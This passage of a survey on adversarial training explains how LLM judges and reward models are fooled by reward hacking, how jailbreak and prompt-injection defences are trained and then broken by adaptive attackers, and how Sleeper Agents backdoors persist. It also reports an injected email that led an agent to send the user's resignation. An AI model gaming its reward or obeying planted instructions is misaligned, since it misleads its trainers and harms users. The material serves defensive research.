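On the strings used in training, every hardened version had a false-positive rate of 1.3% or less, so testing only on those strings would have shown almost no difference between the best version and the worst. The ten most successful strings made poor training data. Kaushik and colleagues similarly found that keeping only the questions that had fooled a model made their data narrower.

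A judge that sees mostly one kind of bad answer may learn to recognize the features of that kind and accept other strange strings. That would explain why the skewed pool failed, but the table has only one training run per row, so the exact size of the jump to 99.9% may not be reliable. When the team repeated the experiment with 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings on the Qwen-based control judge, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%, so using ten strings does not by itself cause the failure. The control judge was more robust to begin with, and its training pool was better balanced.

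Omni-Judge still had a false-positive rate of 15.0% after training on Zhao's ten strings. Zhao's method used truncated solutions for training and kept those ten strings for testing, so this result does not test that method.

The team then searched two of the general-purpose models again and found 3,954 new strings. On these, the Omni-Judge version with equal weight for each class had a false-positive rate of 12.3%, compared with 31.0% for the version trained on strings as found. The false-positive rate of a hardened Qwen3-30B rose from 0.4% on the earlier held-out strings to 10.3% on the new ones. The much larger pool may explain some of that rise.

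Those strings were new, but the search that produced them had not targeted the hardened judges. A search that did target them found no strings that worked on Omni-Judge or Qwen3-30B. This is weak evidence of Omni-Judge's robustness, because the same kind of search had found only 35 working strings before hardening, each effective on only one question. A different kind of attack could still succeed. Another judge, General-Verifier, had a false-positive rate of 0.0% on MATH against the transferred strings, but 32% against answers that imitated the layout of its own instructions.

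### Hardened judges in reinforcement learning

To test whether hardening helps during training, Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. The table covers ten runs per column.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
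|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median wrong answers accepted | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| Runs ending with answers under 30 words on average | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the original judge, 88% of the accepted wrong answers were empty. Hardening cut these from 11,594 to 74 across both problem sets, although the search did not target empty answers. The hardened judge removed most of the false reward, but some policies still ended up writing very short answers, including one on GSM8K that wrote nothing by the end.

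The experiment supports hardening, but it used only one training algorithm, mathematics problems and a very small policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, so none of the runs counted as collapsed even without hardening. The hardened judge was also trained on the strings as they were found, not on the balanced mixture that worked best on Omni-Judge, so the results are not evidence for that mixture.

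Two other judges performed very differently in training than on the fixed strings. General-Verifier had a false-positive rate below 4% on the transferred pool, yet all five training runs that used it collapsed. When the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made one up while grading and then accepted the solution. Omni-Judge was vulnerable to the pool on more than 96% of questions in three of the four problem sets, but training against its original version didn't lead to a collapse because the small policy never happened to write the strings it wrongly accepted.

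### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

These results make sense if reward hacking depends on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a rule that developers can apply before training. For each kind of bad answer, they calculate its exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

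Suppose 2% of a policy's answers claim that an advanced method proves them right, without giving the proof, and the judge accepts 61% of these. Another 1% assert that they are correct and mention theorems without using them, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Multiplying each share by its acceptance rate gives exposures of 0.0122 and 0.0090. If the policy writes 256 answers per training step, the judge rewards about 3.1 answers that claim a method and 2.3 that mention theorems. The policy should therefore start to exploit claims about a method first, although mentioning theorems fools the judge more reliably.

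The 2% and 1% figures come from one of the team's experiments, where they were the shares of the two patterns in the data used to prepare the policy. In measurements from this experiment and a similar one, the policy produced the more common pattern 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, so the true difference in exposure was larger than in the example.

The team used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns of bad answers. On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The team therefore planted the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

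The next table shows how often each measure picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's production rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 patterns planted | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One of the 14 patterns blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | not reported |

In the experiments with two patterns, the team chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. They also recorded their predictions before training, as they did for the runs with a blocked pattern.

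Blocking a pattern means rejecting it by a fixed rule, as a developer might do after discovering an exploit. In two of the four runs, the team blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different one, so the pattern it exploited first didn't change. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other, out of 300 steps.

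The rule made its one wrong prediction because it ignores how often the judge accepts the policy's answers in general. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. Producing the pattern therefore gave little advantage over answering normally, and the policy exploited a less common pattern with a larger advantage. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate, and it ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones slightly more reliably than exposure did.

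Difficult questions made exploitation much more likely. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in question difficulty, exploitation appeared in seven of the runs on hard questions and none of the runs on easy ones. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a normalised reward of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer gets only about 0.35. An empty answer that fools the judge on a question the policy can't solve therefore has a large effect on training.

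Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In the two experiments where the more common pattern spread first despite a lower acceptance rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300 in three of four runs. Once most of the policy's answers are of one kind, any other kind that the judge accepts more often can spread if the policy still produces it occasionally. A developer who hardens the judge against only the pattern with the highest exposure may soon face the next one.

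A judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict whether policies would exploit it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was 93.3% accurate, and a version fine-tuned for grading was 97.9% accurate. But the fine-tuned version accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of questions, compared with 13% for the original. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one of three. Training a model as a judge had reduced false positives in Zhao's control, so the effect of such training evidently depends on the data or method.

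Newer models vary just as widely. Of two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of questions, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5%.

The method measures only bad answers that someone has already listed, and a larger policy may find others. The experiments cover only one small policy, with patterns the team had planted. Still, sampling a policy's answers before training is much easier than repairing a collapsed run. Developers can also use the samples to decide which false positives to address first, which they cannot do by testing the judge alone.

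### Training an attacker to find bad responses

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no reference answer. Developers then often use a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The usual loss is

L = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

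Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find responses that such a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a second reward model as well as the target. When the target's score for a response is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker earns

R(target) − λ · R(second)

where λ is a weight, usually larger than 1. Responses below the average earn less than any of these. With λ at 10, a response that scores 2.0 on the target and 1.5 on the second model earns −13. One that scores 1.0 and −2.0 earns 21. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates fairly highly and the second model rates very poorly.

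The team tested the attacker on three reward models that were then among the best on a public ranking. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one that human raters thought was better. The attacker succeeded in 100% of cases against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, while the 70B Nemotron model favored long texts with gibberish in the middle and the 340B model favored text without punctuation.

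To harden a reward model, the team kept only the attacker's responses on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with a fairly good ordinary response, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

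No person checks these labels, so the method relies on the second model to identify bad responses correctly. Redwood had tried something similar with two classifiers, and its generator learned to write harmless sentences that one of them wrongly flagged. Adv-RM's attacker needs a high score from the target, so it gains little from harmless quirks that lower that score. But it could still produce a good response that the second model underrates.

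In a simulation that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the attacker's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad response only when it is strong.

Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a normal one. The best quality they reached in the simulation was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was to delay reward hacking. The full process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for standard training.

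Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's responses are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them. Something similar happened to Omni-Judge with 50 skewed strings. The attack's failure after two rounds also calls for some caution, because in Go an attack that seemed to have stalled later produced a winning strategy.

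### Combining several judges or reward models

If reward models have different weaknesses, fooling several at once should be harder for a policy than fooling one. Suppose three of them give a response scores of 4, 4 and −2, while another response gets 1.5 from each. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so training on the average favours the response that one model scored as bad. Subtracting the standard deviation changes the results to about −0.8 and 1.5, which favours the response that all three scored as acceptable. But if a bad response gets 4 from all three, the standard deviation is zero and the result is still 4.

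Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies, including 2023 work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. In their own simulation, Adv-RM matched or beat both the plain average and the version that penalises disagreement. With real preference data, it trained more stably than either. One reason to doubt the penalty is that disagreement correlates only weakly with quality for ordinary responses, so the penalty will often lower the scores of good answers. Adv-RM has a related limit, because its attacker can't identify a bad response that both of its reward models overrate.

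Asking the same judge several times offers even less variety. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step before each verdict, then took a majority vote over five attempts. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate on the ten empty strings fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. We can't separate the effects of reasoning and voting because the test changed both at once, but voting didn't make up for either judge's weaknesses.

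*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a language model has complied with a harmful request. Researchers use these judges to measure how often attacks on language models succeed. The audit covered four judges, five ways of making harmful requests, four target models and 6,642 human-labelled responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing.

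People labelled only responses that a separate judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out most obvious refusals. The judges would probably look much better on a random selection of responses. But an attack that keeps trying until a judge labels a response harmful will also end up with responses from the flagged group, and errors on those responses directly affect its measured success.

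One such attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 responses. Suppose a judge flags its responses as harmful for 80% of requests, but only a quarter of the flagged responses are really harmful. The corrected success rate is 20%. An attack with a reported rate of 50%, where 60% of the flagged responses are really harmful, would have a corrected rate of 30% and should rank higher. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful after this correction.

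Combining the four judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings. The audit then tested each judge on responses that the other three had all misjudged, and accuracy fell as low as 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, each would have been about as accurate as usual on these responses.

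*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, because one flagged response is often a false alarm. It also identifies 41 kinds of request that the judges handle more consistently. Restricting the test to these raised average accuracy to only 70%, so developers still need human labels on a sample of flagged responses. They need a new sample when the attack or the target model changes, because the judges' accuracy varied with both.

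## Training language models against hostile prompts

A language model should usually refuse a jailbreak, which is a prompt a user writes to try to get the model to break its developer's rules. If an outsider plants an instruction in an email or web page, which is called a prompt injection, the model should ignore the instruction and carry on with the user's task.

The min-max objective fits both cases if x is the plain request, the perturbation set contains every hostile version x′ of it, and y is the right response. For images, a few PGD steps approximate the inner maximum fairly well. Nobody has a comparable search method for prompts or can say exactly which prompts belong to the perturbation set. Training methods differ mainly in what they use in place of that search and an exact set.

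### Prompts collected before training

StruQ (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) defends against prompt injection by using special separators to mark which part of the input is the user's instruction and which is data. The developers insert simple injections into the data and fine-tune the model to answer the original instruction anyway. They use the standard fine-tuning loss, −log p(y | x′), where x′ is the input with the injection and y is the response to the original instruction.

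SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also uses the wrong response. Each injected prompt comes with a preferred response, which does the user's task, and a rejected one, which obeys the injection. The loss has the same form as the one for reward models:

L = −log σ(β · [g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

Here g is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, and β is a constant. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, it drops to 0.13 if the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 15. Meta SecAlign is an open model trained this way.

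Developers can prepare the attacks for these methods once, so training takes little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning models are more demanding because they write out long reasoning before they answer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* points out that, for these models, both methods have to fit hundreds or thousands of tokens per example.

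### Prompts optimised during training

GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, searches for a short string to append to a harmful request. At each step, it uses gradients to pick candidate replacement tokens, tries many of them, and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one attack. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps to attack a CIFAR-10 image.

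*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of harmful requests, came with a training method called R2D2 that spreads this cost out. It keeps a pool of attack strings and improves them by a few GCG steps at a time as the model changes, instead of starting again for every update. From time to time it replaces part of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The loss on an attacked prompt is

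−log p(refusal | x′) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | x′))

The first term makes refusal more likely, and the second makes compliance less likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful. Even with the shared pool, training a 7-billion-parameter model took more than a hundred GPU-hours.

The trained model resisted GCG's strings of odd tokens very well, but did much worse against attacks in which another language model rewrote the request in ordinary prose. Robustness transferred as unevenly between these attacks as it had between kinds of image perturbation.

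### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then computes new lists, called activations. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against the most harmful small change to the embeddings, alongside ordinary data to preserve usefulness. This took orders of magnitude less computation than searching for tokens, and the models became more resistant to attacks made of real text, including GCG.

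That transfer is a little surprising, because most perturbed embeddings fall between tokens and correspond to no text. A rewritten request may also differ in length from the original and share no words with it, so no small perturbation of the original would produce it.

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to activations in the hidden layers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) searched for the perturbation that made a harmful reply most likely, then trained the model to give a safe reply despite it. If many differently worded attacks produce similar activations, training against one perturbation could protect against all of them. The team reported better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2, again with orders of magnitude less computation.

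### Redirecting or matching internal states

Circuit Breakers (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) needs no search for attacks during training. The developers run harmful and harmless texts through both the original model and the one in training, then compare the activations. The loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h₀))
- on harmless text, ‖h − h₀‖

Here h₀ is the original model's activation, h is the new one, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. The harmful-text term reaches zero once the two are at right angles. By then the model usually can't continue the harmful reply coherently and may produce nonsense. Since the method acts on the states that accompany harmful output, the wording of the request should in principle matter less.

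Consistency training asks for the same behaviour with and without the hostile wrapping. In the output-level version, the original model answers the plain prompt, and developers fine-tune the model to give that answer to the hostile version too. The activation-level version matches internal states instead:

L = sum over ℓ and t of ‖h(x′)[ℓ, t] − h₀(x)[ℓ, t]‖²

The sum runs over every layer ℓ, but only over the token positions t that the two prompts share at the end, typically about six formatting tokens just before the reply. For a disguised request for explosives, the target is the original model's state on the plain request, which it would refuse. For an injected email, the target is the original model's state on the clean email. Nobody has to write a correct response, but the method depends on the original model handling the plain request or clean email well.

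Developers can compute the plain prompts' activations once and store them. Each training step then takes a single forward and backward pass on the hostile prompt, no matter how long the model's reasoning would have been. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks* used 500 injected prompts and 500 harmless ones to train each model against injection, and about 100 of each against jailbreaks.

### Attacks without a tight budget

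The main test of these defences so far is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. Their automated attacks used gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, or an evolutionary search in which a language model kept revising the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers. For each defence, they chose the approach they thought most likely to work.

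Meta SecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. The trained attacker had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. Many of its prompts were written to look like messages from the system's operator. The team checked the successes by hand, so the results don't depend on the kind of judge that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found unreliable.

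Nasr and colleagues argue that training language models on fixed or weak attacks fails once the attacker adapts, as it did in image research. In their view, only training that optimises attacks as the model trains has given meaningful robustness, and only against the space of attacks it used.

The argument is plausible, but the study tested it only indirectly on language models. The 12 defences did not include R2D2 or the two methods that perturb embeddings and activations. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective. It asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and flags the text if the word doesn't appear. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks in tests that included some adaptive ones, but the trained attacker got past it every time. One successful attack redefined the terms of the user's task instead of telling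 the model to abandon it. Training against optimised attacks is evidently not enough if the optimisation never finds the attacks that an opponent will try.

Automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected subset of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Several hundred people have an obvious advantage over one program, but a defence that has survived only automated attacks could still fail against human attackers.

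The team set no tight limit on computing power, and argues that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day's work on a cluster of GPUs can break it. That standard makes sense when a single successful attack would be a disaster. But if an attacker needs thousands of successes, using little computing for each, a defence that adds a day of computing per attack would help a lot. The 96% figure doesn't show whether Meta SecAlign adds a day, a minute or nothing.

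### A new attacker for each defended model

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks*, a May 2026 study of consistency training, used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each combination of model and defence. The attackers had a fixed budget.

For prompt injection, the attacker was a model of 1.5 billion parameters that made about 19,200 attempts during training. The goal, as in the fixed attacks, was to make the target begin its reply with a certain word. In the test, the attacker wrote eight suffixes for each case, and the case counted as a success if any of them worked. Without a defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases.

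| Target model | Output-level, fixed attacks | Output-level, adaptive | Activation-level, fixed attacks | Activation-level, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 80.6% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 42.6% | 34.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 57.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 3.1% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 96.3% |

In another set of results in the same paper, both adaptive-attack figures for Gemma are 100%. A developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have picked Gemma as one of the safest models, although it was the easiest to break.

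Some of the gap comes from how successes are counted. The fixed-attack figures are averages over single attempts, while the adaptive figures count a success if any of eight suffixes works. With 63.0% of cases broken on that measure, the average suffix's success rate could be as low as 7.9%, which is still about forty times the 0.2% for fixed attacks.

GPT-OSS-20B with activation-level training is the exception, since the adaptive attacker did slightly worse than the fixed attacks despite having eight tries. An attacker can always reuse the fixed attacks, so the adaptive attacker's 37.0% success rate can't be the worst case. This model's resistance also came with lower task completion. It completed the user's task without obeying the injection, in at least one of the eight tries, in only 39.8% of cases, compared with 68.5% with output-level training. On the other four models, activation-level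 training did better on this measure too, though on some the difference was small.

The jailbreak results are much more favourable. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, was given the target's earlier replies and a score for each. It had up to 40 tries at each of 85 harmful requests it had not trained on. A few more results come from the requests it had trained on. The attacker succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests when the target had no defence.

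| Target model | Output-level, fixed attacks | Output-level, adaptive | Activation-level, fixed attacks | Activation-level, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 36% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 30% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.0% | 15% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 1% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 14.3% | 57% | 11.2% | 33% |

The attacker had almost no success against three of the models with activation-level training. But it made only about 1,800 attempts in training, less than a tenth of the number allowed for injection and under 1% of the queries that GCG uses for one suffix. It also had no access to gradients, and the paper warns that an attacker with such access might succeed. These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues because the two studies gave their attackers such different resources. The injection tests also differ,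 since AgentDojo involves agents that use tools over many steps. Nobody had yet tested consistency training in that setting.

Further experiments suggest why matching activations worked better against jailbreaks. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that had already decided to comply. Models with activation-level training still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of those with output-level training complied. In the activation-trained models, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning starts, so corrupting the reasoning rarely changes it.

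In Qwen3-8B, the defence shifts the activations in roughly one direction. Subtracting that shift made the defended model comply with most jailbreaks again. Someone with the weights could therefore switch off the defence without writing a clever prompt.

Activation-level jailbreak training lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83.1% to 75.2%. The other four models lost between 2.7 and 5.8 points. Every model lost fewer points with output-level training.

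### Failures that training never elicits

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that somebody manages to produce. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied what happens to the failures it misses. They gave language models a backdoor, so that the models wrote a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally. They then had another model write prompts that provoked the phrase without the marker, and trained the backdoored models to respond properly to those prompts.

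After this training, the model hardly ever wrote the phrase in response to such prompts, but it still wrote it almost every time the real marker appeared. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

At first, the bad behaviour is set off not only by the trigger but also by some prompts that merely resemble it. Training on these similar prompts, labelled correctly, moves the decision boundary inwards, so fewer prompts set off the behaviour. The training loss is equally low whether the backdoor has gone or has shrunk to exactly the prompts that nobody tried. The developer's measured failure rate also falls towards zero in both cases, so the model looks safe even if the backdoor remains.

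The researchers planted this backdoor deliberately and gave it a sharp trigger. Accidental failures may not be so clearly separated from the prompts around them. Latent adversarial training might help remove such a backdoor, because a search over activations could find the state that the trigger produces without finding the trigger itself. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it removed backdoors more effectively than the methods they compared it with, even though their training didn't use the trigger. This result is encouraging, but it is limited to backdoors that researchers knew how to plant and check.

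### Retraining assistants that people already use

Companies keep retraining their assistants as new attacks appear, much as KataGo's developer did. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against instructions planted in the untrusted data that some of its tools read. Google reports that training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance to these attacks. It combines this training with separate detection models and system-level safeguards. Google says it aims to push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot.

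OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack an agent that clicks and types in the user's browser. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it on a simulation of the agent, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times before producing a final version. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should find weaknesses sooner than they do.

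One attack it found was an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks, prioritizing those that currently worked, and released the new version to all users. OpenAI also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

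This is closer to optimising attacks inside training than any defence in the group that Nasr's team broke. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it is hard to say how well it works. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions, which would limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

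### Filters around the model

Developers can also train separate models to screen prompts and replies, as Anthropic's researchers did in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of both, and added versions rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. In an automated test, the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took about 24% more computation. In a public contest soon afterwards, four people got past the filters on all eight harmful questions.

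Filters trained on known attacks have the same weakness as assistants trained on them. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors of prompt injections and let the attacker see each one's score. The attacker's adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

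A probe is a filter that uses less compute because it is a small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. Developers use the same kind of harmless examples to reduce over-refusal in assistants.

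The probe the researchers selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless look-alikes and 0.7% of ordinary prompts. If a million ordinary prompts arrived along with 100 attacks, it would flag about 7,000 harmless prompts and catch 91 attacks. The researchers therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold. In a combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to a language model. This system makes fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model filter.

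The probe missed only 2.4% of attacks altered with published jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive, but the final version rewrites each attack once, without feedback from the filter. They dropped the feedback because an earlier version that used it had worked no better. An attacker who could learn from which attempts the filter caught might do better. The team says that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

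Safeguards outside the model can make a larger difference against prompt injection. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. With the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, a larger reduction than switching to Opus 4.5 alone would have achieved.

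### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now report how attack success grows with the number of tries. The table gives recent figures for prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan ran one benchmark for the first row and a different one for the last four, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
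| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Later Gray Swan benchmark | not reported | 16.5% at 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Later Gray Swan benchmark | not reported | 20.0% at 15 |

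The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With extra safeguards, Opus 4.6's rate on the graphical interface was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. The remaining rows, from July 2026, appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

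Repeated attempts help attackers less than they would if each attempt were independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once in over 99% of cases. The measured rate was 63%, so some cases must be much harder than others. A single-attempt score is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do, and the newest figures stop at 15 attempts.

A model's resistance to attacks can also vary widely between settings. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but usually failed to resist them when using a graphical interface. A developer choosing a model for an agent needs the attack success rate for the kind of work the agent will do.

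By July, browser agents had improved too. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users meet, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. That bound does not apply to attackers who have seen the defence, because they will not choose their scenarios at random.

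Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. But the published rates don't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other changes between versions. Comparing companies is harder still because, according to VentureBeat, as of May 2026 OpenAI had published a single injection score, based on known attacks on one kind of tool, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.
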